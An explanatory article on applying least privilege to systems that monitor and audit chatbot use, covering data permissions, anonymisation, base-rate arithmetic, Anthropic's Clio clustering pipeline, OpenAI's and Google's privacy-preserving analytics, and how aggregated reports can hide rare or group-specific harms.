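# Least-privilege access for AI monitoring and audit systems: what they can and cannot see

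## What does least privilege mean for a system that watches AI?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. A backup program, for example, needs to read files but not to install software.

Least privilege also applies to the oversight of AI. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems monitor how people use them, and outside auditors sometimes check the companies. Both handle private material, since people write to chatbots about their health, jobs and marriages. Companies therefore often give monitors and auditors counts instead of conversations, withhold names, and don't let them change anything. One such tool, Anthropic's Clio, summarises conversations that no employee reads. These limits protect users but can also hide evidence of harm.

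### The 1975 principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is mainly meant to limit the damage an accident or error can cause. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to check when someone suspects misuse. The paper compares the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

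When Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 list of principles, least privilege was among the five still thriving, and it appeared in almost every security textbook in the survey. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, applies least privilege to both users and the processes that act for them, so the principle covers automated monitors as well as human analysts.

The 1975 paper anticipated the kind of access that AI monitors now get. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a file whose owner lets others learn only the average of its contents, or certain statistical totals, but no single entry. They added that statistical tests might still uncover the entries. They considered monitoring through a log of break-ins a weak safeguard, because a clever intruder could alter the log. Smith found that by 2012 event logging and auditing had become an essential part of every secure system.

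Most current writing on AI and least privilege is about restricting the AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the principle to agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as editing files or sending messages, and recommends limiting an agent's capabilities to what its current task requires. Restricting a monitor is a different problem because excess access mainly gives it information it shouldn't have, whereas an agent with too much access may break something. The closest equivalent in the literature on agents is in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which sets least privilege at several levels. One is the data level, which covers how much output a tool returns and which sensitive fields it blanks out.

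### Monitors and audits

A monitor continuously watches an AI system's use or behaviour and reports problems as they turn up. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines monitoring more broadly, as any measurement of a system after its release, continuous or not. An audit examines a system or a company against stated criteria over a limited period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The organisation being examined, called the auditee, usually holds the data.

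A specific audit criterion determines what access the auditor needs. To check whether a company deletes conversations after thirty days, for example, an auditor needs the deletion logs, the storage settings, and perhaps a sample of what is still on disk, but doesn't need to read the conversations. A monitor that looks for trouble in general has no such criterion to define what it needs.

Auditors may need more access, though. Brundage and colleagues want them to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", and propose rising levels of assurance, with the auditor relying less on the company's word at each one. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out material deception. An auditor who must detect deception needs more access than one who only has to find mistakes, and least privilege, read literally, allows that access.

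### Five permissions

"Access" is too coarse a word for what a watcher has. It breaks down into five permissions, which a company can grant or withhold separately:

- **Detail:** does the watcher get the raw record, a summary, or only a total?
- **Identity:** does the record carry a name, a code, or nothing that points to a person?
- **Linkage:** can the watcher connect several records to the same person, account or group?
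- **Retention:** how long do the records remain available?
- **Write access:** can the watcher change, block or delete anything in the system it watches?

Here is an invented line from a chatbot's log:

> 12 November, 21:14. Account: Joan Pell. Request: "Write a letter from Dr Osei at Millbrook Surgery asking the pharmacy to release my sleeping tablets early." Outcome: letter written.

Suppose Pell's account has asked for similar letters from three other surgeries in the same month. Each row of the table removes one permission, in addition to those removed in the rows above it.

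| Permission removed | What the monitor still gets | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole line, the three earlier requests, and a control that suspends the account | – |
| Write access | The same text and history, without the control | Stop a fifth letter |
| Identity | The same text and history, under "user 7f3a" | Tell anyone who the user is |
| Linkage | The text alone, with no code | Connect the four letters |
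| Retention | The text while software processes it, then nothing | Return to the line in December, when a pharmacist reports a forgery |
| Detail, down to a summary | "User wants a letter from a doctor to a pharmacy" | Tell a forger from a surgery's receptionist |
| Detail, down to a total | "Medical letters: 412 this week" | Know that this conversation took place |

In this case, the limit in the linkage row does the most to hide the fraud. Four letters from four surgeries look like fraud, but one letter looks like it could be a routine request from a receptionist. For a different harm, the limit in another row would matter most.

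The permissions also depend on each other. To link records over time, a company has to keep something from each of them, even if only a code and a topic. But it can keep a total without keeping the records, because software can add one to a running count and discard the text. Detailed text can also reveal who someone is. With Pell's name removed, the text still mentions a doctor and a surgery, which might be enough for somebody who lives nearby to identify Pell. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent's permissions can look harmless one at a time but create a risk in combination, and that an agent that cannot read sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access to it. A review that checks each of a monitor's permissions separately can likewise approve one whose codes, linked histories and full text together give a detailed account of a person's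 life.

### Codes are not anonymity

The row with "user 7f3a" shows pseudonymised data: a code stands in for the name, and one person's records remain linkable. Anonymised data is data from which no person can reasonably be identified, and it is much harder to produce. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, put a draft standard out for consultation in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three tests:

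1. No record contains a unique combination of attributes belonging to one individual.
2. Nobody can match the records to other information about the same person.
3. Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

Data that passes all three is safe to treat as anonymous. A failure calls for further analysis and does not settle the matter alone.

One of the EDPB's examples is an app that strips the names from its users' location data and keeps each user's track over 24 hours. The track shows the user in one residential building every night and in one office every working day, which reveals their home address and workplace. Totals can also reveal personal data. In another example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report mentions six engineers, five of whom make up a product team that costs €480,000. Anyone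 with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what is published, is one response to this kind of subtraction.

Whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. An AI company that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data. An independent research institute that receives the coded records, and has no realistic way to identify anyone, may hold anonymous data. A contractor that analyses the same records on the company's behalf holds personal data, because the EDPB judges the contractor's data from the company's position. The same file could therefore be personal data for a hired monitoring firm and anonymous for an independent auditor.

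The legal definition of personal data looks fairly stable for now. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, though this is a negotiating position and not yet law.

### Why limit the watcher?

A monitor with full access is itself a hazard because it gathers in one place information that would otherwise be scattered across millions of separate conversations. Rao and colleagues list the risk that monitoring may infringe security and privacy among the barriers to doing it, and cite language models in therapy apps as an example.

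Least privilege also applies to the people who run the monitoring system, who can misuse their access without meaning harm. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an airline whose reservation agents can book seats but cannot print the passenger list, so police who want the list have to ask a manager at the right level. An analyst who can search every user's chats by name could hand them over without that check.

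Intruders are another risk. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) maps the ways into the software that human overseers use, including the overseers' own login and their superiors' access. Good security reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In one EDPB example, a research institute with state-of-the-art protection still plans for the possibility that its table will leak over the years, through a hacker or somebody's mistake.

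The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a rule close to least privilege, called data minimisation: an organisation may process only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. Least privilege is also defined by what is "necessary". The regulation does not cover anonymous data, but the EDPB points out that data protection rules do cover the processing that turns personal data into anonymous data. A monitor that reports only totals is therefore still subject to the law if its software read the conversations to produce them.

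Limits on monitoring can have commercial motives as well as protective ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that AI developers have an incentive to compete by offering less monitoring or shorter data retention, because customers may prefer it. A limit adopted to win a contract can look identical to one adopted to protect people, but it may not leave the monitor with what it needs for its task.

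### When the harm is rare

Two numbers describe how well a monitor detects a known kind of harm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Take an invented monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and give it a million conversations.

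| Prevalence | Harmful conversations | Correctly flagged | Flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The monitor has the same true and false positive rates in every row, and only the prevalence of harmful conversations changes. With prevalence p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, false flags on harmless conversations outnumber correct flags unless f is also tiny. For half the flags to be right in the bottom row, the monitor could flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

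This is a privacy problem as well as a nuisance, because reviewers usually sort the flags by opening the conversations. In the bottom row, reviewers who open every flagged conversation read about 111 innocent ones for each harmful one. The strictest limit on the monitor's access doesn't always give users the most privacy overall, because a monitor that sees only one-line summaries may be unable to tell forgers from receptionists. It then has to flag both, which sends more innocent people's raw records to a human reader, or flag neither, which lets the forgers through.

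### A task that nobody can write down

Both rates assume that someone has already defined what counts as harmful, but much of the point of monitoring is to find what nobody has thought of. Rao and colleagues list tracking unforeseen outputs as one of its purposes, and a participant in their workshops said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Least privilege grants only the access a task requires, and nobody can specify in advance what access a monitor will need to find unknown harms.

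Designers of AI agents face a milder version of this problem, because an agent receives its next task before it needs the new permission, whereas a monitor's task may become clear only after the harm has happened. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack that read-only access to a single code repository would have prevented, but the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which meant writing code. According to the paper, least privilege is rarely achieved in practice, and agents need authority that can change as their work does.

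A company can give a monitor too little access by granting only what its list of known harms requires. If the list covers weapons and self-harm, the monitor gets detailed access for those and a weekly count for everything else, so Pell's letters appear only in the count for "medical letters". The company can also make the opposite mistake and grant access to everything in case something turns up, but then least privilege no longer excludes anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that developers should judge a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials as well as by the attacks it prevents. That is sound advice, but false denials are very hard to count when the system being restricted is a monitor, because the company discovers one only if the harm comes to light some other way, such as through a call from a pharmacist.

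A third option is staged access, which starts with totals and opens more detail when a stated condition is met. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea in 1975. They defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a human can judge whether the access is needed. Staging works only if the totals look odd when something is wrong, and a weekly count of 412 letters doesn't look odd because one of them is forged.

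## How can a monitor summarise conversations that nobody reads?

In the methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe, a language model reads the raw text of every conversation in a sample, and the company's researchers get only a label, a count or a short description. These methods limit what people can see and what the software can output, but the software still has full access to the text.

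A monitor can count "medical letters" each week only if somebody has already listed that category. Anthropic built Clio to find categories without such a list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's purpose as finding "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights by August 2026, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

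### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose Joan Pell's session on 12 November ran longer than the log line showed, and she asked for the letter from Dr Osei, told the chatbot to imitate the surgery's real letterhead, and finally asked for a lasagne recipe.

If Clio's random sample includes this session, a model reads all of it and answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. These include the user's overall request, the language of the conversation and how concerning it is on a scale of 1 to 5. Ordinary code extracts simple facts such as the number of messages. For open questions, the model must answer in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns, and "assume neither good nor bad faith". Pell's session might be summarised as "The user's overall request is to write a letter from a doctor asking a pharmacy to release medication early."

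This step removes Pell, Dr Osei and the surgery, as Anthropic intends. It also removes the lasagne and the letterhead, which was the best evidence of forgery. The concern score might reflect the letterhead, since the model that assigns the score has read the whole session, but a 3 out of 5 doesn't include a reason. A question about impersonation would have preserved more of the evidence, if someone had thought to include it before the run.

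Next, Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers act as coordinates, so summaries with similar meanings end up close together. Pell's summary lands near "draft a note from a GP to a chemist", although the two share few words, and far from anything about Python.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts these points into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For a large sample, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster.

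Pell's summary is now in a cluster that probably also contains those of receptionists, carers and patients' relatives, and nothing in it distinguishes her from them. K-means puts every conversation in exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot site, span several topics. It adds that two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

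A model then names and describes each cluster, using 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. The name, at most ten words long, might be "Draft letters between medical practices and pharmacies". In a cluster of 400 conversations, Pell's summary has a one in eight chance of being among the 50, so the model will probably write the description without it.

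Finally, a model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, grouping them under progressively broader headings. The broadest headings omit much of the detail. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asks for concepts that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically, and another wants to reduce the load on a graphics processor. Both requests end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Pell's letter might sit under "Assist with writing and correspondence". An analyst can click down from there to the pharmacy cluster and see its size or mix of languages, but can't open the conversations in a research run.

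### Four privacy layers

Four measures along the way are meant to keep private information out of the results:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private details.
2. Software discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to omit private details again.
4. A model checks each finished description and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

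The minimum group size counts accounts as well as conversations because one person could otherwise fill a cluster alone. Even if Pell asked for 500 letters, they would count as only one account. This layer can also hide her letter from the analyst. If only a handful of people write to pharmacies, their cluster falls below the minimum and the analyst never learns that it existed. Anthropic now merges some undersized clusters, so the letters might instead appear in a mixed group with insurance forms and appointment requests.

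The final check uses a scale from 1, for text that could identify an individual, to 5, for text with no identifying details. Anthropic accepts a 3, which means the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people. The scale measures only how identifiable people are, so a sensitive subject doesn't lower the score. One example in the model's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5 because it could be about anyone.

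Of the four layers, only the minimum group size is a fixed rule, while the others depend on a model following instructions or judging well. Tamkin and colleagues explain that they rely on several imperfect layers and on testing because formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) call this kind of protection heuristic and offer a mathematical alternative named Urania.

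The raw conversations also remain on Anthropic's servers during this process. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees get no access to these conversations when the company uses Clio for research. But a small number of authorised staff can enter the secure environment where Clio runs and open individual records, and a separate version for safety work can trace results to accounts. Access rules therefore limit who may read the conversations, but the system doesn't make reading them impossible.

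### The 2024 tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested the individual steps, the pipeline as a whole and the privacy layers.

| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the conversation? | 200 real conversations | 96% did |
| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 cluster assignments | About 97% did |
| Does it end up under the right broad topic? | 19,476 synthetic transcripts on 20 topics | 94% did, against 5% by chance |
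| Does it do so when the topic is harmful? | 19,488 synthetic transcripts on 18 topics | 84% did |
| Do cluster descriptions contain private information? | 5,000 real conversations | None did |

To calculate the 94% figure, the researchers needed conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had a model split these into narrower ones and write chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the topics. The researchers then supplied the 20 topics as headings, and Clio assigned each cluster to one of them. Accuracy ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

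That is good evidence that Clio can distinguish investment from theology in many languages, but weaker evidence about Pell, because the test supplied the correct headings and in normal use Clio has to create them. When Clio created headings for the same transcripts, it filed a significant fraction of the geopolitics chats under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The test chats were probably also tidier than real ones, since a model wrote them to order on one topic each.

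For a monitor, the 84% on harmful topics is the more relevant figure. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the models' tendency to avoid such material, which also made the test transcripts worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. The figure measures only how accurately conversations were sorted by topic. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic warns readers not to cite the published accuracy when the model judges its own behaviour or a user's emotional state, because the 2024 tests didn't cover those judgements.

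Checking the summaries required an exception to the rule against reading conversations. Reviewers read 200 conversations without account details, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety software. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations that covered several topics. The model usually kept the more harmful request, which suggests that a summary of Pell's conversation would mention the letter and omit the lasagne.

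In the privacy test, a model scored raw conversations, their summaries and the cluster descriptions. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Every cluster description scored 4 or 5. In a validation test on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, the scoring model judged 98% correctly.

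This result is encouraging, but the scoring model also does the final check in Clio, so a kind of leak that it fails to recognise would pass both the check and the test. The sample of descriptions may also have been small. The paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, and at that rate 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 descriptions. Even if several per cent of all descriptions contained private information, a sample of 50 could contain none.

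By the same estimate, processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Of that, $45 goes on reading and summarising the conversations, and the rest on describing and arranging the clusters. A person reading one conversation a minute would need nearly 1,700 hours. The expense of reading stored conversations used to protect most of them, even from the company that held them, but at these prices it no longer does.

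### OpenAI's fixed categories

A monitor can use language models to sort messages into categories chosen in advance. OpenAI's researchers did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sampling one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A language model called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and other models then labelled each message by topic, by whether it concerned paid work, and by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. The topic list had 24 categories, and the most detailed list, of work activities, had 333. These models also received the ten preceding messages, since a message such as "10 more" is meaningless without context. The researchers saw only the labels, and their software didn't display the text.

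The method would probably label Pell's request "personal writing or communication", not for work, and "doing". But it samples one message per conversation, and if it draws the last one, it leaves out the request and counts Pell's session as "cooking and recipes".

Changes in a fixed category's share are easier to interpret than changes in a cluster's, because the category keeps the same definition from month to month. Chatterji and colleagues could also check their classifiers against human judgement without reading private chats, by using WildChat, whose users had agreed to make their conversations public. However, a new kind of misuse has no category of its own and is counted under an existing one. The sample also left out deleted conversations and banned accounts. That makes sense in a study of ordinary use, but the banned accounts would be the most useful ones for a monitor looking for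 misuse.

The researchers used a data clean room to compare usage with occupation for about 130,000 users. A clean room lets two parties run approved calculations on their combined data without either seeing the other's records. This one withheld results for any group of fewer than 100 users, so 99 anaesthetists would be left out or merged into a larger group such as "medical professionals". In February 2026 the company began a regular public release called Signals, which OpenAI (2026) says uses minimum group sizes and differential privacy.

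Researchers can link records without seeing the text of conversations, as two OpenAI studies did. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran classifiers on the conversations of heavy voice-mode users, without human review, and compared the results with the same users' survey answers. *Work at the Frontier* links classified messages to the roles that business customers gave when they signed up. A monitor that worked the same way could detect that one account had requested letters from four different surgeries without showing anyone the text.

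### Google's protected hardware

With Clio and ChatGPT, users have to trust each company to follow its own rules. Google has built a system that outsiders can partly check. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, designed it to protect individuals even if the company running the service tries to spy on them.

The user's phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it. A key service releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and only when they run inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware whose contents even the machine's operator can't inspect. A language model in that environment reads the text and assigns it a category. Other software limits how much any one upload can contribute to the totals, adds random noise to them and releases the result. The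 code is public, and the phone won't upload anything unless a public log contains both the policy and the key service's software.

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones, for users who had agreed to share data. They set the differential privacy parameter, ε, to 1. Roughly, including or leaving out one person's data can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 2.7. An analyst can freely change the question put to the model, because even a question aimed at one person produces only a noisy total.

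*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives the example of someone who records a reminder to call an insurance office and mentions a client's name, policy number and home address. Only a contribution to the count for "Reminder" leaves the hardware.

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. An operator might still learn something from the size of the encrypted files or the timing of the programs. Users have to trust that the chip's manufacturer isn't colluding with Google, and outsiders can't verify that the system deletes data on schedule. The noise hides a single upload, so a developer who wants to hide everything a person uploads in a week must schedule the uploads accordingly. The protection also restricts which model can read the conversations. In June 2026 Google's production system was still running a small, 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary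 processors.

A guarantee this strong also makes monitoring harder. Pell's letter would barely change the published totals, and if a total did look suspicious, Google's staff couldn't open the records behind it the way Anthropic's authorised staff can.

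## Which harms do aggregated reports reveal, and which do they hide?

Aggregated reports reveal harms that many people cause in similar ways, but they tend to hide harms that are rare, affect a small group, or happen after the conversation ends. Most of the published successes come from Anthropic's safety staff, who began using Clio in 2024 to look for abuse. They ran it with several of its privacy limits switched off, so their results are weaker evidence about restricted monitoring than they first appear.

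### What Clio caught

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, a large cluster consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

In the second case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one violation of this kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the third, a large amount of traffic came from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

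Repetition was the main evidence in the spam case. A reviewer who opened a single conversation would have seen an ordinary marketing request. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so rewording a request doesn't necessarily move it to another cluster. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these schemes would have evaded tools that search for matching text.

Anthropic treated a suspicious cluster only as a lead, though, and did not automatically ban users for being in one. A few designated staff opened the conversations and decided what to do. That caution seems right, because at the 3% error rate from the 2024 tests, about 30 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 could have nothing to do with the abuse.

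Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations where Claude did this. Before that year's US election, a model picked out conversations about US politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, do some manual review and remove accounts, mostly for ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibited.

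Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports only about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings. Clio probably accounts for just some of them, since Anthropic first applied it to elections around the time of the US vote.

### Errors in the safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes made by Anthropic's existing classifiers, programs that flag conversations likely to break the company's rules. For each cluster in a random sample, they compared the average concern score, from 1 to 5, with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

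The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no such relationship. That is fairly strong agreement, but it leaves about half of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5), and the useful clusters were those where the two disagreed.

Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores, which suggests false positives. They included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and advice on choosing profile pictures. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, such as how much damage a paladin's sword does. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the CVs triggered flags because they contain so much personal information, which also appears in attempts to track or target someone.

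Other clusters had high concern scores and few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% of those in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. A missed flag doesn't mean the user got the material, because Claude may have refused.

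This is a good use of aggregated data, since an engineer can fix a classifier that flags CVs too readily without knowing whose CVs they were. One of its two weaknesses is that the comparison treats the concern score as the truth, although it is another model's estimate. The scores matched human rankings well in a check of 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84), but a harm that both the scoring model and the classifiers miss produces no disagreement to investigate.

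The comparison's other weakness is that it uses cluster averages. Suppose Joan Pell's cluster contains 400 letters between doctors and pharmacies. Four are forgeries with a concern score of 4 and the rest score 1, so the average is 1.03. The classifiers could miss all four forgeries and the cluster would still look fine.

### The limits that the safety team lifted

In Anthropic's safety runs of Clio, authorised staff could trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic also dropped two of Clio's four privacy layers for these runs: the minimum group size and the final check of cluster descriptions.

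Tamkin and colleagues state this plainly, but readers can easily miss it because the research and safety versions have the same name. The spam, role-play and resale cases show that clustering helps a monitor that can also learn who is behind a conversation and read it, but not what a monitor could do with aggregated reports alone.

Under the research limits, the spam cluster would probably have passed the minimum group size, because it was large and involved many accounts. An analyst would then have seen a percentage and a heading about search-engine keywords. But 500 accounts run by one spammer could produce the same heading as 500 shopkeepers promoting their own websites. The role-play would probably also have appeared as a topic, but without the identical prompt that exposed the accounts, since a two-sentence summary records what the user wanted, not how they phrased it.

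The resale case looks the most likely to disappear from aggregated reports. It involved only "several" accounts, which might be too few to pass the minimum, and the clue was how much traffic they generated. An analyst with only aggregated reports could not have identified the accounts to remove in any of the three cases. The classifier comparison would have been affected least, because it needs only averages and some of the errors it found were in common kinds of conversation.

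A 2026 pilot provides more direct evidence about restricted access. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights, as Clio is now called, but saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) reports that some categories still revealed violations of its rules, such as a group of people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. So aggregated reports can reveal misuse, at least when it is common enough to form a category. These results don't show how much misuse was too scattered to form one.

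Anthropic shared most of these categories with the researchers. It altered or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. The reason is fair, since publishing a working method of evasion would help other abusers, but new methods of evasion are among the things an outside monitor would most want to know about.

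The pilot also left out whole groups of customers. According to the appendix Anthropic published with it, all the conversations came from people on free or individual paid plans. The data included no business customers or developers who connect their own software to Claude, so no category could reveal what they did.

### Five conversations in 250,000

Anthropic's analysis of the 2026 US midterm elections shows that even a large sample can contain only a handful of records of a rare harm. *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company took a random sample of 250,000 US consumer conversations from 21 to 27 September. The percentages below come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the approximate counts are those percentages multiplied by the sample size.

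| Kind of conversation | Share of the sample | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

Each percentage is a share of all the sampled conversations, whatever their topic. If all five violations were among the 1,275 conversations about elections, about 0.4% of those conversations (1 in 255) broke the rules, compared with 1 in 50,000 for the whole sample. Both figures are correct, but the whole-sample figure sounds far more reassuring.

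Five may also be too high. According to EconoTimes, the 0.01% for voting advice is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for chance variation in the sample. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample may have contained only about one violation. The calculations that follow use five as an illustration.

A count of five depends heavily on chance. Counts of rare, independent events approximately follow a Poisson distribution. If samples of this size contain λ cases on average, the probability that one sample contains exactly k is e^(−λ)λ^k / k!. An average of 1.6 would produce five or more cases only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 11.7 would produce five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average is therefore 1.6 to 11.7 cases, or roughly 6 to 47 per million conversations. A rise from five cases in one month's sample to ten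 in the next could easily be chance.

That range doesn't account for labelling errors. If the model wrongly labelled one in 50,000 harmless conversations as a violation, it would add about five false cases to the sample.

Now suppose the software withholds any cluster of fewer than 50 conversations. (The figure is invented, though minimums around this size are common.) The five violations are too few to form a visible cluster of their own. At best they end up in a broader one, such as "Write political content".

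At the same rate, Anthropic would need a sample of 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 violations. Because the count varies from sample to sample, a sample of that size would have only about an even chance of containing at least 50. A 95% chance would require about 3.1 million conversations. The violations would also have to be similar enough to form one cluster. If half were fake statements by candidates and half were false instructions for voters, they would probably form two clusters, and the sample would have to be twice as large.

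Clio could process 2.5 million conversations for about $1,220 at 2024 prices, so money isn't the main obstacle to using a larger sample. It would reduce privacy somewhat, since software would read ten times as many conversations, even if no employee read any of them.

A model can answer a fixed question about every conversation, such as "Does this request break the election rules?", and count the violations even if they don't form a cluster. But someone has to think of the question first, and the company has to be willing to publish a count as low as five.

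### What finding nothing means

Suppose the sample had contained no violations. If a share p of all conversations break the rules, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, which is 12 per million for a sample of 250,000 conversations. A clean sample is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with 1,200 violations in every 100 million conversations.

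| Conversations sampled | Expected cases at 20 per million | Highest rate that finding none leaves open | Chance of including any case of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 5 | 12 per million | 22% |
| 1 million | 20 | 3 per million | 63% |
| 2.5 million | 50 | 1.2 per million | 92% |
| 10 million | 200 | 0.3 per million | Over 99% |

These figures are the best case because they assume that the software recognises every violation it reads. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent, because each step makes errors and abusers may disguise what they are doing.

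The date of the sample also matters. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If 0.4% of those had broken the rules, as in the illustration, a sample of 250,000 would have contained about 50 violations instead of five. Anthropic reports that misuse remained rare during the elections, but the cluster could have reached the minimum even if the rate of violations among election conversations had not changed.

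### Averages that hide a group

An aggregated report can hide a common harm if the harm is concentrated in a small group. For example, suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100,000 users, 5% of them minors, and an update makes its replies somewhat safer for adults but much more dangerous for minors.

| | Users | Harmed before the update | Harmed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 300 (6%) |
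| Adults | 95,000 | 1,900 (2%) | 1,425 (1.5%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,725 (1.7%) |

The harm rate for minors triples while the overall rate falls, so a monitor that reports only the overall rate would record the update as an improvement. Adults outnumber minors 19 to 1, so a small change among adults outweighs a large one among minors. With the adult rate at 1.5%, the rate for minors would have to reach 11.5% before the overall rate returned to 2%.

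A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading average. The company has to report figures for minors separately, which requires some way of knowing which users are minors.

Splitting the data can also make groups too small to report. The 300 harmed minors are well above a minimum group size of 50, but if they are spread evenly over 20 languages, each language has only 15, and a report by age and language would withhold all of those figures. An analyst who suspects that the update is dangerous for Portuguese-speaking teenagers in particular couldn't check.

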